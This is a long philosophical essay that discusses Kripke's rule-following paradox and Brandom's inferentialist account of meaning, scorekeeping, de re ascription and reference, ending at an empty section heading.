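Jones might say that she means the function her calculator computes. If she is referring to its written program, the sceptic can reinterpret that program as he can any other instruction. If she means the program as an abstract mathematical object, something still has to connect the calculator with that program rather than another.

That leaves the physical machine, which is finite and can break down. Feser (2012) explains in *Kripke contra computationalism* that an output is a malfunction only relative to the program the machine is running. Suppose the machine displays 5 for 68 + 57. That is a malfunction if the program is for addition, but it is the right output if the program is for quus, in which case 125 would be the malfunction.

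Even when a calculator works perfectly, we can ask which function it computes. One with an eight-digit display shows an error message for 99,999,999 + 1. We say that it adds and has run out of room, but we could also say that it correctly computes a function that gives the sum when it fits on the display and an error message otherwise. If we appeal to the designer's intention that it add, the sceptic will ask what made that intention about plus.

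This is a serious difficulty for the view that a mind is a program running on a brain, because the physical facts about a brain might not determine which program it runs. It also applies to a neural network that adds short numbers correctly and fails on long ones. Theories that appeal to a device's history of selection or training are attempts to define malfunction without relying on a designer.

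### What a speaker ought to say

Kripke thought that nearly all the objections to the dispositional theory came down to one, that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." If Jones meant plus, she should say 125 if she wants to keep to what she meant, but it doesn't follow that she will, since she may be tired or careless. A disposition is only a fact about what she would do.

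Philosophers have understood Kripke's claim that meaning is normative in two ways. In his 1989 paper, Boghossian took it to be the familiar fact that words have conditions of correct use. If "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and to nothing else. Other philosophers take Kripke to mean something stronger, that the meaning of a word places its speakers under an obligation. Boghossian later remarked that some readers counted him as a strong supporter of the normativity thesis and others as a strong opponent.

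Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss accept that words have conditions of correct use but deny that these conditions create obligations. Calling a hare a rabbit is incorrect, because "rabbit" isn't true of hares. But a person may have a good reason to say something false, and the word means the same in a lie as in an honest report. On this view, Jones ought to say 125 because she wants to get the sum right or is doing someone's accounts, not because of what "+" means. Daniel Whiting defends the stronger thesis that obligations do follow from meaning by allowing other considerations to override the obligation not to misapply a word.

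The critics have the simpler explanation of lying, and if they are right, a theory of meaning doesn't fail just because it describes what people are disposed to do. But it must still distinguish correct uses from incorrect ones. Finite dispositions and systematic mistakes make that hard whether or not speakers are obliged to speak correctly, so the sceptic can drop the claim that they have this obligation and keep the challenge. Brandom, by contrast, builds his account of meaning on social norms.

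### The sceptical solution

If there is no fact about what anyone means, it seems to follow that no one means anything, and then the sceptic's own words are meaningless too. Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable". A *straight* solution would avoid it by finding a fact about what someone means. The *sceptical* solution, which Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, grants that there is no such fact and argues that our talk of meaning does not require one.

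The sceptical solution asks when people may say "Jones means plus" and why saying it is useful, instead of asking what would make it true. They may say it when Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and her mistakes are ordinary ones. If she answers 115 to 68 + 57, she seems to have forgotten to carry, but an answer of 5 would not look like an ordinary mistake. Such judgements are useful because we rely on one another. For example, a customer who asks for five red apples needs a grocer who counts the same way.

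A person considered in isolation has nobody to check her answers. Whatever seems right to her is right, so there is no difference between following a rule and merely thinking she is. Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that a language cannot be private in this sense. Members of a community agree in their answers, and this agreement cannot be explained by their all having grasped the same rules.

Blackburn objected that a community's dispositions are finite too, so they fit a function like quus as well as an individual's do. Wright (1984) likewise held that a community is no better able than a solitary speaker to secure objective meaning. These are strong objections to the theory that agreement *makes* "+" mean plus, but the sceptical solution is supposed only to describe how people judge one another, not to be that theory.

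But Boghossian points out that a description of how we judge one another cannot show that every possible language must have a community. He also doubts that the description is accurate. If Smith knows that she is drunk, she will require Jones's answers to be the correct sums rather than to agree with hers, and that test doesn't refer to a community.

His deeper objection is that the sceptical solution is contradictory when it says that "Jones means plus" is meaningful but states no fact. This claim assumes that truth is a real property that only some meaningful sentences are candidates for having. But whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means, so if there are no facts about meaning, there are no facts about which sentences are true, and truth is not a real property.

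### Irreducible facts about meaning

Boghossian thinks that nobody can coherently accept the sceptic's conclusion, so he looks for a mistake in the argument. The candidates so far were facts of other kinds that might constitute meaning plus by "+". Perhaps meaning plus is a fact of its own kind, which doesn't consist in anything else.

Kripke considered this and called it desperate. He objected that it would be mysterious how a state of a finite mind could settle the answers to infinitely many problems, and how Jones could know without inference that she was in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian replies that Kripke needs an argument against such states and gives none. Boghossian finds the idea implausible for words but is sympathetic to it for thoughts. Colin McGinn adds that Kripke was content, in his earlier work on names, to leave meaning unreduced.

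John McDowell thinks the problem comes from assuming that understanding a rule always means interpreting it, and he rejects that assumption. If Jones can grasp a rule without interpreting it, the series of rules for applying rules never starts. This is a good reply to the argument about marbles and counting, but it leaves unexplained what makes plus rather than quus the rule she has grasped.

Boghossian later wrote that Kripke's argument is best understood as showing that content is not reducible to natural facts, not that there is no content. He has also used the point about finite dispositions to argue for the stronger claim that meaning, if it is determinate, does not even *supervene* on facts of other kinds. On this view, two people could be alike in every other respect, including their behaviour and their brains, while one meant plus and the other meant quus.

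## Brandom's case that inference within a social practice confers content

Kripke's sceptic asked how facts about what Jones is disposed to say could make one answer correct and another a mistake. In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom blames this puzzle on the habit of contrasting how people use words with how they ought to use them. People do use words incorrectly, so a description of their practice can count some uses as incorrect. He therefore starts from correct and incorrect moves and tries to explain content in terms of them. The sceptic can still ask what makes a move correct. Brandom answers that this depends on a social practice, in which speakers have commitments and entitlements because they treat one another as having them.

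### The parrot and the reporter

According to Brandom, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held that observing that something is red takes two abilities. In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom explains this with the example of a parrot that squawks "That's red" at red things. The parrot could be as accurate as a person with good eyesight, but it has only one of the two abilities.

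The parrot and the human reporter both have a reliable responsive disposition, a stable tendency to respond in one way to red things and differently to others. Such dispositions are common. Iron rusts in damp air but not dry, and a land mine explodes under a heavy load but not a light one. Sellars and Brandom agree with empiricists that nobody could know anything about the world without such dispositions.

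The parrot cannot use "That's red" in what Sellars called the game of giving and asking for reasons. The reporter's grasp of her claim's inferential role is practical know-how, so she need not be able to recite any rules. She also endorses the claim, so others may ask her to defend it. The parrot's squawk is good evidence that something red is nearby, but only the listeners infer this, as they would infer the temperature from a thermometer reading.

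In *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom puts the parrot on a level with a pigeon that has learned to peck a certain button at the sight of red, since the parrot's ability to produce words makes no difference here. He then imagines a practice in which the proper response to red things is to make a certain noise. People can now make the noise correctly or incorrectly, but it still expresses no concept, because nothing follows from it and nobody can ask for a reason for it. On his account, therefore, social norms confer content only if they govern reasoning.

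The reporter looks at the thing and says that it is red, without inferring it. Her report is noninferential in that sense, but what it says still depends on its links with other claims. Brandom concludes that no language could consist of reports alone, because an utterance is a report rather than a noise only if speakers can draw conclusions from it or ask for reasons for it. Speakers of a supposed reporting language would therefore have to make inferences too, for example by treating "That's scarlet" as a reason for "That's red". Sellars allows a language in which every word has a reporting use, provided that every word also has an inferential use.

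One of Sellars's stories shows that a person can exercise one of the two abilities without the other. John, who works in a tie shop, can tell green ties from blue ones by looking. After the shop installs electric lights, he keeps calling ties green that turn out in daylight to be blue. He learns to say "It looks green" under the lights instead of "It is green". He is still disposed to say "green", but he withholds his endorsement because he has reason to think the claim would be false.

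### Material inference

On this account, the inferences that give words their content are mostly material, such as the step from "Lightning is seen now" to "Thunder will be heard soon". Many philosophers would call that argument incomplete and add the premise "If there is lightning now, there will be thunder soon", which makes the argument valid by its logical form.

Brandom explains formal logic in terms of the inferences people already accept in practice, rather than the reverse. Anyone who calls Leo a lion is committed to Leo's being a mammal, even if their language has no word for "if". Once the language acquires that word, they can state this inference by saying, "If Leo is a lion, then Leo is a mammal." On this view, an inference is formally valid if it stays good however we replace its non-logical words, and that definition assumes we can already tell good inferences from bad ones.

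Brandom also draws on Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. If the step from *p* to *q* were good only with "if *p* then *q*" as a further premise, the longer argument would need a further premise of its own, and so on without end. The regress shows that some inferences are good without an added premise, but a defender of the traditional view can say that only logical inferences are. Brandom's better argument is that people with no logical vocabulary could still reason well about lions and thunder.

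An inferential account of content must also say which inferences contribute to a word's content. Quine denied that there is a principled line between inferences that are good because of meaning and those that are good because of the facts. Brandom (2007), in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, says Sellars replied by counting the inferences that would still hold if things were different. If a coin in someone's pocket were copper, it would melt at copper's melting point, so that inference belongs to the concept of copper. The inference from "This coin is in my pocket" to "This coin is copper" does not, even if every coin there happens to be copper, because a nickel put in the same pocket would not become copper. On this view, scientists who discover a new law of nature also change their concepts. Brandom thinks Sellars's reply is workable, but he prefers to count all the good inferences,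 which makes the content of each sentence depend on its links with many others.

### Weak, strong and hyperinferentialism

Brandom distinguishes three claims about how much inference contributes to content. *Weak inferentialism* holds that a sentence's inferential connections are necessary for its content. If none of the inferences it now supports were correct, it would mean something else. He thinks nobody should dispute this. Even a philosopher who starts with reference will agree, because what a sentence represents determines when it is true, which in turn determines what follows from it.

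*Hyperinferentialism* holds that inferences from sentences to sentences are sufficient for content. The logician Gerhard Gentzen proposed this for logical words, where it is plausible. One rule for "and" lets a speaker infer "It is cold and it is wet" from "It is cold" and "It is wet" together, and another lets the speaker infer either part from the whole. Someone who has mastered both rules seems to know everything about what "and" means.

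The same treatment fails for "red". A person might know that "red" follows from "scarlet" and excludes "green" without being able to pick out a single red thing. Applying the word to red things on sight is an essential part of using it correctly, and no inference from one sentence to another captures that. Brandom says there would be little reason to take inferentialism seriously if it were limited to this form.

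Brandom defends *strong inferentialism*, which holds that inferential role, construed broadly enough, is sufficient for content. A broad inferential role includes material as well as logical inferences, and incompatibilities such as the one between "square" and "triangular". Most importantly, it includes the circumstances in which a word correctly applies and the consequences of applying it, even when these are not sentences. For example, seeing a red thing warrants saying "red", and stopping the car may be a consequence of saying that the light is red.

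Brandom's example of such a consequence is a culture in which white is the colour of death and people shun whatever they associate with death. When they see white things, they apply their word for white to them and then avoid them. By using the word, they endorse the step from seeing to avoiding, which Brandom counts as inferential in a broad sense even though neither the sight nor the avoidance is a sentence. Their word would therefore differ somewhat in meaning from the English word "white", although both apply on sight to the same things.

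A critic could object that this defines "inference" so broadly that it includes the causal links it was supposed to be an alternative to. The objection has some force, because strong inferentialism does not claim that reasoning could produce the content of "red" without any contact with red things. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom says that causal responsiveness and rational endorsement are "equally essential" to concepts like this one. He disagrees with causal theorists about what makes the contact relevant. He holds that a response to red things contributes to the content of "red" only because speakers can use the response as a reason.

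### Keeping score

Brandom compares the practice of giving reasons to a game in which every player keeps score on all the others. The score records two normative statuses. A *commitment* is what a claim binds a speaker to, and an *entitlement* is a right to a commitment, which might come from evidence or someone else's testimony.

Commitment and entitlement are both necessary. If a speaker says, "The swatch is red," she also commits herself to its being coloured. Without such consequences, her words would make no difference to what else she should say or do, and it would be hard to see them as a claim. A person may have an odd belief from which nothing follows (Brandom suggests "cows look goofy"), but not all of anyone's beliefs could be like that. Entitlement matters because asking for reasons would be pointless if speakers were automatically entitled to everything they said.

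Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. For instance, someone can promise to work in the office all day tomorrow and also promise to drive a friend to the airport that afternoon, but they are not entitled to both commitments. Brandom sees room for such conflicts as an advantage of his account over theories that identify beliefs by what they cause. Those theories have difficulty with contradictory beliefs, because a person can't be in two states that cause incompatible behaviour, but people often have conflicting commitments.

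Commitment and entitlement together yield three kinds of inference. In a *commitment-preserving* inference, anyone committed to the premise is committed to the conclusion. If all the yachts in a harbour are sloops, anyone who says a particular yacht is there is committed to its being a sloop, even if she doesn't know it. In an *entitlement-preserving* inference, the premise gives a reason for the conclusion, but other facts can defeat that reason. A red sky at night is a reason to expect good weather, but a falling barometer is a reason to expect a storm.

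The third kind depends on incompatibility. If Inc(*p*) is the set of claims incompatible with *p*, then

*p* incompatibility-entails *q* exactly when Inc(*q*) ⊆ Inc(*p*),

where ⊆ means "is included in". "The swatch is vermilion" entails "The swatch is red" because whatever rules out its being red also rules out its being vermilion. The reverse fails, because "The swatch is crimson" rules out vermilion but not red.

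Any entailment of this kind also preserves commitment. A person who asserts *p* becomes responsible for answering challenges to it, and a challenge is an incompatible claim. If everything incompatible with *q* is also incompatible with *p*, then every challenge to *q* is a challenge to *p*, so anyone who asserts *p* must be ready to defend *q* as well.

When a speaker asserts something, a scorekeeper updates the speaker's score in three steps:

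1. Add the commitment to the claim itself and to everything that follows from it by commitment-preserving inferences.
2. Add entitlements to whatever the claim supports by entitlement-preserving inferences.
3. Remove any entitlement to a claim that is incompatible with one of the speaker's commitments.

An assertion also changes other people's scores by licensing them to repeat the claim and use it as a premise. If somebody challenges them, they can refer the challenger to the original speaker, who has taken on a duty to justify the claim. A speaker who fails in this duty loses the authority to license anyone else.

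Brandom gives the assertions of competent speakers a default authority, so speakers don't have to answer every "Why?" If they did, their duty to give reasons would be endless. A claim stands until someone with at least as good an initial entitlement asserts something incompatible with it.

### A conversation in the tie shop

Suppose Ann and Ben are in John's shop, looking at a tie under the electric lights, while a bystander, Cara, keeps score. At first Cara knows nothing about the lights. The table shows how Cara scores Ann and Ben on the claims that the tie is green, that it is blue and that it is coloured.

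| Move | Ann is committed to | Ann is entitled to | Ben is committed to | Ben is entitled to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: "The tie is green." | green, coloured | green, coloured | none | green, coloured |
| Ben takes the tie to the window: "No, it's blue." | green, coloured | coloured | blue, coloured | coloured |
| Ben: "Look at it in daylight. These lights make blue ties look green." | green, coloured | coloured | blue, coloured | blue, coloured |
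| Ann looks: "You're right, it's blue." | blue, coloured | blue, coloured | blue, coloured | blue, coloured |

Ann's first remark entitles Ben to say that the tie is green but does not commit him to it. When he says that it is blue, he and Ann have challenged each other, so Cara suspends their entitlement to both colour claims until one of them gives a reason. Neither has challenged the claim that the tie is coloured, so both keep their entitlement to it.

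Ben then gives a reason, as he is obliged to. Ann can't yet rely on his word that the tie is blue, because she is still committed to its being green, which blocks her entitlement to say it is blue. Once she withdraws that commitment, she gains the entitlement.

If Cara had known about the lights from the start, she would have attributed to Ann a commitment to "green" but not an entitlement to it. Different scorekeepers can therefore keep different scores for the same conversation. Brandom later uses such differences to explain what we are doing when we say what someone's claim is *about*.

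Observation can also change a score without anyone else speaking. In another of Brandom's examples, a microbiologist infers from a patient's symptoms that an infection is due to *E. coli*, which is Gram-negative. She then stains a sample and sees it turn purple, which indicates that the bacterium is Gram-positive. She now has incompatible commitments and is entitled to neither. Under the rules she must change something, but she has to work out for herself whether the stain, the record of the symptoms or the diagnosis is wrong.

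### Two doubts about the score

Brandom argues that "The tie is blue" means more than that people will let one another call it blue, even though scores depend on how people treat one another. He compares it with "I am entitled to claim that the tie is blue". "Rational beings never evolved" is incompatible with this claim about entitlement but not with "The tie is blue", at least as far as the inferential rules for colour words go, because a thing's colour does not depend on there being anyone to judge it.

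The same test works in the other direction. Suppose there is no tie, and something is stimulating Ann's optic nerve exactly as a blue tie would. She might still be entitled to her claim, but the claim would be false. The test shows that speakers can use "The tie is blue" to say something that goes beyond their own attitudes. A Kripkean sceptic will still ask whether those attitudes are enough to settle which claims really are incompatible, and the test does not show that they are.

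The other doubt concerns the two statuses themselves. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that commitment and entitlement cannot be analogous to obligation and permission, as Brandom says they are, and doubts that commitment is normative at all. A person who is obliged to do something is ordinarily also permitted to do it, but Brandom's game requires that speakers can be committed to claims they are not entitled to, as Ann was after Ben gave his reason. This seems to be a fault in the analogy more than in the scorekeeping. Still, it means that Brandom cannot appeal to our familiar understanding of duties and permissions to explain the two statuses, and has to rely on what speakers do with them.

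### Reliability, knowledge and belief

If a parrot can be as reliable as a person, why do reasons matter so much? *Reliabilists* hold that a true belief can be knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot justify it. In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, Brandom accepts this for some cases but denies that reliability could replace reasons in general.

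His main case is an archaeologist who can tell Toltec from Aztec pottery at a glance. She doesn't trust this ability, so she always runs chemical and microscopic tests before she publishes. But her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are nearly always right. When the tests confirm her impression that a fragment is Toltec, her colleagues can reasonably say that she already knew it, even though she had no reason that she herself accepted.

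Such cases are unusual because the archaeologist must not believe she is reliable. If she did, she could cite her reliability as a reason. Workers who sort newly hatched chicks by sex may have no idea how they do it, but they eventually learn that they are good at it. People with blindsight can guess at shapes and colours that they insist they can't see, but they don't form beliefs about them, so Brandom has to invent a "super blindsight" in which they do. He grants that holding a belief on that basis would be irresponsible, but it would still be a belief, and it could be knowledge.

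Brandom denies that *all* of a community's beliefs could be held without reasons. To treat someone as reliable about colours is to accept an inference from "She says it's red" to "It's red". People who never gave or accepted reasons could not make that inference, so they could not treat anyone as reliable or unreliable. They would be like measuring instruments that nobody reads. But everyone in a community could have reasons for their beliefs. Children could first learn to sort lollipops by colour, and start making claims about colours only when adults had found them reliable. If someone then asked for a reason, they could answer, "I can tell by looking."

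Brandom admits that this argument is not decisive. He puts more weight on the point that knowledge requires belief. He argues that a state is not recognisable as a belief if it could never be a reason for another state or have one as its reason, and that without beliefs there is nothing for reliability to turn into knowledge. He challenges anyone who disagrees to distinguish beliefs from rust and exploding land mines in another way, and says he knows of no plausible alternative. This leaves causal theorists to supply one, which they would look for in a state's function or history.

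Brandom also argues that the physical facts alone don't settle whether someone is reliable, because they don't determine which region to assess him in. In Alvin Goldman's example, a man looks at a real barn in a county where the other 999 apparent barns are façades. He correctly believes that it is a barn, but he would have believed the same of any façade, so he seems not to know it. Now suppose that the state's other ninety-nine counties have only real barns. He is unreliable within the county but reliable within the state, and if the other states have only façades, he is unreliable within the country.

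Brandom treats each verdict as an inference from a different premise. The premise that the man is in this county makes it a bad idea to rely on his word, and the premise that he is in this state makes it a good one. Both premises are true, so someone deciding whether to believe him has to judge which inference to endorse. The example shows that calling a person reliable involves choosing a comparison. Brandom's further conclusion, that reliability plays no part in giving beliefs their content, doesn't follow from the example, and his case for it depends on his view of what a belief is.

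### Animals and infants

The obvious objection is that many creatures seem to have contentful states without ever giving reasons or defending a claim. A dog that has seen its owner put a ball behind the sofa will look for it there. If someone has secretly moved the ball, it seems natural to say that the dog was mistaken. An infant who reaches behind a cushion for a hidden toy also appears to have an expectation that could be wrong.

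The parrot example makes Brandom's view look more compelling than these cases do. As Brandom describes the parrot, its squawk is connected with nothing else it does. The dog's state, however, guides its search, combines with its desire for the ball and changes when it finds nothing. So the parrot's squawk may lack content because it is isolated, rather than because the parrot takes no part in a social practice. If such connections within one animal are enough for content, content does not require scorekeeping.

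Brandom replies by limiting his claim to conceptual content and setting aside "other sorts of contentfulness". He acknowledges that an approach like his, which begins with what is special about concept users, may fail to do justice to what they share with other animals. He also mentions in passing the "representations of noncognitive creatures". He can therefore allow that something in the dog represents the ball's location, while denying that the dog believes anything in the sense that a person does. When the dog finds nothing behind the sofa, its state changes, but the dog does not treat the earlier state as a commitment to which it was not entitled.

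Dogs and people do differ in this way, but the limit makes the thesis less ambitious. If content is whatever makes a state accurate or inaccurate, the dog's state seems to have content, and the parrot argument gives no reason to deny it. The argument supports the narrower conclusion that a speaker can make a claim only if they can treat it as something that needs reasons and can itself serve as a reason.

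A further problem is how infants enter the practice. Sellars answers that adults first train a child's responses, then gradually begin to treat some of them as claims, much as they do with the children sorting lollipops. This explains how a sound like "red" could acquire a new social status before the child has the concept. It leaves open what the infant's states were like before training, and whether the child could have learned to give reasons without already representing the cushion and the toy.

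## Whether Brandom's account yields determinate reference

Brandom's scorekeepers track claims, and making a claim takes a whole sentence. Nothing so far explains how the words "the tie" in "The tie is blue" come to refer to a particular tie. Many theories of meaning start with that relation and build sentences out of words that already refer. In *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, Brandom argues that this is the wrong place to start, because picking out an object achieves nothing until the speaker says something about it. He must therefore work back from the content of sentences to the reference of the words in them.

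Brandom rejects the view that people could reason first and refer later, which he calls *reductive* inferentialism: "There is no inference without reference." According to his own *expressive* inferentialism, we can describe a practice entirely in terms of commitments and inferences, and any practice that fits the description will already contain words that refer. He then tries to explain, in the same terms, what people are doing when they say what someone is talking about.

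### Singular terms

A *singular term* is an expression, such as "Benjamin Franklin" or "the inventor of bifocals", that purports to stand for one thing. It can't be a premise or a conclusion by itself, so Brandom looks at what happens to inferences when one term replaces another. Anyone who accepts that Franklin invented bifocals is committed to inferring "The inventor of bifocals was a printer" from "Benjamin Franklin was a printer", and vice versa. Replacing one predicate with another may work in only one direction. For example, "Franklin walked" implies "Franklin moved", but not the reverse. Brandom uses this difference to characterize singular terms as expressions whose substitutions for one another always work in both directions.

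In *Brandom's Burdens*, a critical review of *Articulating Reasons*, Fodor and Lepore (2001) offer a counterexample. "Father was at Magdalen" implies "Father was at Oxford", because Magdalen is an Oxford college, but the second sentence doesn't imply the first. Brandom replies that this one-way pattern would have to hold in every sentence containing the two names, and it doesn't. The implication runs only from Oxford to Magdalen in the case of "Peter has never set foot in Oxford" and "Peter has never set foot in Magdalen".

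Brandom treats a predicate as a whole sentence frame, such as "... walked", so a sentence with "not" contains a different predicate. This answers the objection that "not" reverses predicates in the same way, since "Franklin did not move" implies "Franklin did not walk". Brandom admits, though, that ordinary English needs some tidying before his test applies to it.

Substitution also requires expressions that people can use more than once. If Ann points at a tie and says "That is blue", her next "that" may pick out something else. She can keep talking about the tie by saying "It would suit Ben", because "it" stands for whatever her "that" stood for. This is *anaphora*, and on Brandom's account the pronoun inherits the substitutions that were open to the earlier expression. Ben can also pick up Ann's "that" by answering "No, it's green", even if he has no other word for the thing she pointed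 at.

### Saying what someone is talking about

The main philosophical use of "of" and "about" is in reports of what people think. Franklin invented the lightning rod, but in an example from Brandom, the historian Henry Adams thought Franklin had only popularised it. It would be absurd to report that Adams believed *that* the inventor of the lightning rod did not invent it. But we can truly say that Adams believed *of* the inventor of the lightning rod that he did not invent it. The first report is a *de dicto* ascription, which gives the belief in terms the believer would accept. The second is a *de re* ascription, which identifies what the belief is about in terms the believer might reject.

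Brandom takes these to be two ways of reporting the same belief, which differ in who is responsible for the words. Some philosophers have instead taken them to report two kinds of belief. Brandom imagines a sly prosecutor who says, "The defense attorney believes a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness." The attorney protests that what he believes is that the man who just testified is trustworthy. The prosecutor agrees, and adds that the evidence shows this man is a pathological liar.

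The two lawyers agree that liars make bad witnesses but disagree about whether this man is a liar. That disagreement is unclear from the prosecutor's sentence. A fair report would be that the defense attorney claims *of* a pathological liar that he is a trustworthy witness. In that report, the prosecutor attributes to the defense attorney the claim that the man is trustworthy, and himself undertakes the claim that the man is a liar.

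Brandom's general rule has two steps. Suppose that, on A's score, B is committed to F(*t*), where *t* is a singular term.

1. A may say, "B claims that F(*t*)."
2. If A also accepts that *t* = *t′*, then A may say, "B claims of *t′* that F(it)", whether or not B accepts the identity.

In the courtroom, *t* is "the man who just testified", and *t′* is the prosecutor's description of him as a liar. Scare quotes do the opposite. A politician who says "Those 'patriotic freedom fighters' massacred the entire population" makes the claim herself but leaves her opponent responsible for the description.

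*De re* reports let people use what others say. A shaman believes that drinking a liquor distilled from the bark of a certain tree prevents malaria. A visitor may not know whether to agree until she learns that the liquor is quinine and can report that he believes *of quinine* that it prevents malaria. *De re* reports also help people predict behaviour. If Nicole wants to shoot a deer and believes of a cow that it is a deer, the *de dicto* report of her intention explains why she pulls the trigger, while the *de re* report predicts what she will hit.

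Fodor and Lepore object that a *de re* report stays true under any true description of the object, whether or not the person making the report accepts that description. Suppose the witness is the judge's cousin and nobody in court knows it. The attorney has still claimed of the judge's cousin that he is trustworthy, although the prosecutor doesn't know enough to report it that way. If Brandom answers that the prosecutor *ought* to accept the identity, then using a singular term correctly would require knowing every true identity that involves it, which only an omniscient being could do.

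Brandom's rule is better read as saying what someone who makes a *de re* report takes responsibility for. If it stated when such a report is true, the objection would be decisive. A listener who knows about the cousin can make the further report and score it as correct. Brandom also allows that people can be bound by a norm without knowing everything it requires. But this defence depends on which identities really hold, rather than which ones somebody accepts, so he needs an account of truth that goes beyond acceptance.

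### Whether two people can mean the same thing

Brandom counts every good inference toward content, and what follows from a claim depends on what else the speaker believes. Since no two people share all their beliefs, it seems no two people mean the same thing by anything. Ernest Rutherford would have meant something different by "electron" from what physicists mean now, so it is hard to see how a modern physicist could disagree with him about whether electrons orbit the nucleus.

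Fodor and Lepore think that including material inferences makes this worse. Thunder follows lightning because of the laws of meteorology, not a rule of language, and nobody knows more than a fraction of such facts. If grasping a concept means mastering all its material inferences, "only God has any concepts".

One of Brandom's replies, which he takes from Quine, is that speakers can mean different things by a word and still refer to the same things. Rutherford and his successors, for example, were all talking about electrons. Another is that a listener understands a remark if she can work out what it commits the speaker to, given his beliefs, and what she may conclude from it, given hers. Communication, on this view, doesn't consist in copying a meaning from one head to another. Brandom compares it to Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers dancing, where they perform one dance though he steps forward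 while she steps back.

This second reply describes much ordinary conversation well, but it assumes that the listener can tell which of her own words to match with the speaker's. When he says "deer" and she reports that he believes of a horse that it is a deer, she has matched his "deer" with her "horse" by looking at the animal in front of them both.

Fodor had also argued that partly overlapping meanings don't help. Rutherford agreed with us that electrons have negative charge, but "charge" must have meant something different to him too. Brandom answers that the two speakers at least share the sounds and some of the responses. Both apply "electron" on seeing lightning, and both avoid bare metal that they say carries a strong current. An interpreter can map one speaker's pattern of moves onto the other's, and the closer the fit, the better the understanding. Loeffler (2013), in *Belief ascriptions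 and social externalism*, adds that the worry is sometimes overstated, because people with very different beliefs may still accept the same substitutions for a word.

Brandom's most ambitious reply distinguishes a speaker's *conception*, the inferences she is disposed to draw, from the *concept* she applies, the inferences that are actually correct. The concept binds everyone who uses the word. Because copper melts at 1084°C, a person who calls a coin copper has committed herself to its melting at that temperature, even if she has never thought about melting points. Two people can therefore share the concept while holding different views about copper.

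The appeal to norms doesn't persuade Fodor and Lepore. They say that if one person accepts the step from "dog" to "animal" and another doesn't, the two accept different norms. That is true, but the same norms could still bind them both. This reply succeeds if something determines that one particular norm binds both speakers, so the problem of shared meaning becomes the problem of determinacy.

### Understanding new sentences

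People can understand sentences that nobody has uttered before, and the usual explanation is that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they combine. Fodor and Lepore argue that inferential roles don't combine in this way. In Brandom's own example, we can't infer that an apple is red just from its being ripe, or just from its being a Macintosh, but we can from both together. The inference depends on what colour ripe Macintosh apples happen to be, and no one could work it out from the separate roles of "ripe" and "Macintosh".

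Brandom starts with familiar sentences and finds what each word contributes by replacing it with others. He can then recombine the words into new sentences and work out their substitution inferences. He argues that this method is as powerful as standard formal theories that build sentence meanings from word meanings. He accepts that the method does not yield the apple inference. He says that languages are compositional "with respect to their substitution inferences", and that people may have to look at the world to discover what else follows from a new sentence.

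This explains how a listener can begin to understand a sentence she has never heard. But it leaves a gap between what she understands and the sentence's content, which includes inferences she couldn't have worked out from its words. Brandom accepts this gap because he never supposed that speakers fully grasp the concepts that bind them. Fodor and Lepore, by contrast, think a theory of content should explain what speakers grasp.

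### Applying the permutation argument

Substitution sorts singular terms into groups. "Flopsy" and "Ann's rabbit" belong together if each can replace the other, while "Rex" and "Ben's dog" form another group. This shows which terms share a referent, but not what that referent is. The permuted interpretation that assigns the dog to "Flopsy" also assigns it to "Ann's rabbit", so every good substitution remains good, and a pronoun still has the same referent as the term it picks up.

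*De re* ascriptions don't settle which assignment of referents is correct either. If Cara says, "Ben claims of Flopsy that she is white," she links something Ben said to her own word "Flopsy". A permutation of Cara's language reassigns "Flopsy" and adjusts "claims of" to match, so her report is still true. She has matched her word with Ben's without showing what either word refers to. We would expect this from Quine's thesis that we can say what foreign words refer to only relative to a translation into our own language.

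Brandom's broad notion of inferential role also includes perception and action. Whether these tie "Flopsy" to the rabbit depends on what the norms are about. Suppose a norm allows people to say "Flopsy is here" when that rabbit is in view. This norm connects a scene with a whole sentence. On the permuted interpretation, "Flopsy" stands for the dog, but "is here" applies to the replacements for whatever is here, so the sentence is still true exactly when the rabbit is present. A commitment to feed Flopsy leads to the same bowl of hay on either interpretation. Norms of this kind rule out an interpretation on which "Flopsy is here" is true whenever the dog is present, but they don't rule out the permutation.

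Suppose instead that the norm connects the word with the animal, so that people should apply "Flopsy" only to this rabbit. They follow the rabbit around the garden, teach the name by pointing to her and correct anyone who uses it for another animal. The dog has no part in this practice, so an interpretation that assigns the dog to "Flopsy" misdescribes it. Lewis made the same kind of point about causation when he argued that the practice has to *conform* to the constraint, and that reinterpreting a sentence about the constraint is not enough.

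Brandom can appeal to norms of this second kind. *Generative Linguistics Meets Normative Inferentialism* (Pereplyotchik 2021), which is sympathetic to Brandom, describes his treatment of perception as requiring reliable causal links between perceptible objects and the creatures that perceive them. But then the dealings with the rabbit rule out the dog as the referent, and inference among sentences contributes nothing to ruling it out.

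Causal contact is good at excluding dogs and cherries, but it helps less with rabbit parts and rabbit stages, which are present whenever the rabbit is. Inferential structure is better at excluding these. If the expression that Quine's linguist translates as "is the same as" lets speakers swap terms in every sentence, it functions as identity. It can't mean "belongs to the same animal as" if speakers call a rabbit's foot white and its ear brown, because the foot and the ear belong to the same animal but the terms for them can't be swapped. A defender of the parts reading can still reinterpret the colour words, but then has to face Evans's objection. Neither causal contact nor inferential structure seems able to exclude both kinds of alternative.

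A word can also *purport* to refer without succeeding. Nineteenth-century astronomers believed in a planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. They could substitute "Vulcan" for "the planet inside Mercury's orbit" and report one another's beliefs as being about it. The word's use met all of Brandom's requirements for a singular term, but the planet did not exist. Pereplyotchik points out that Brandom means to explain purport first and leave success for later. Brandom's account of purport is detailed and plausible, but it doesn't follow that a word which purports to refer to one thing has exactly one candidate referent.

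### Gerrymandered regularities

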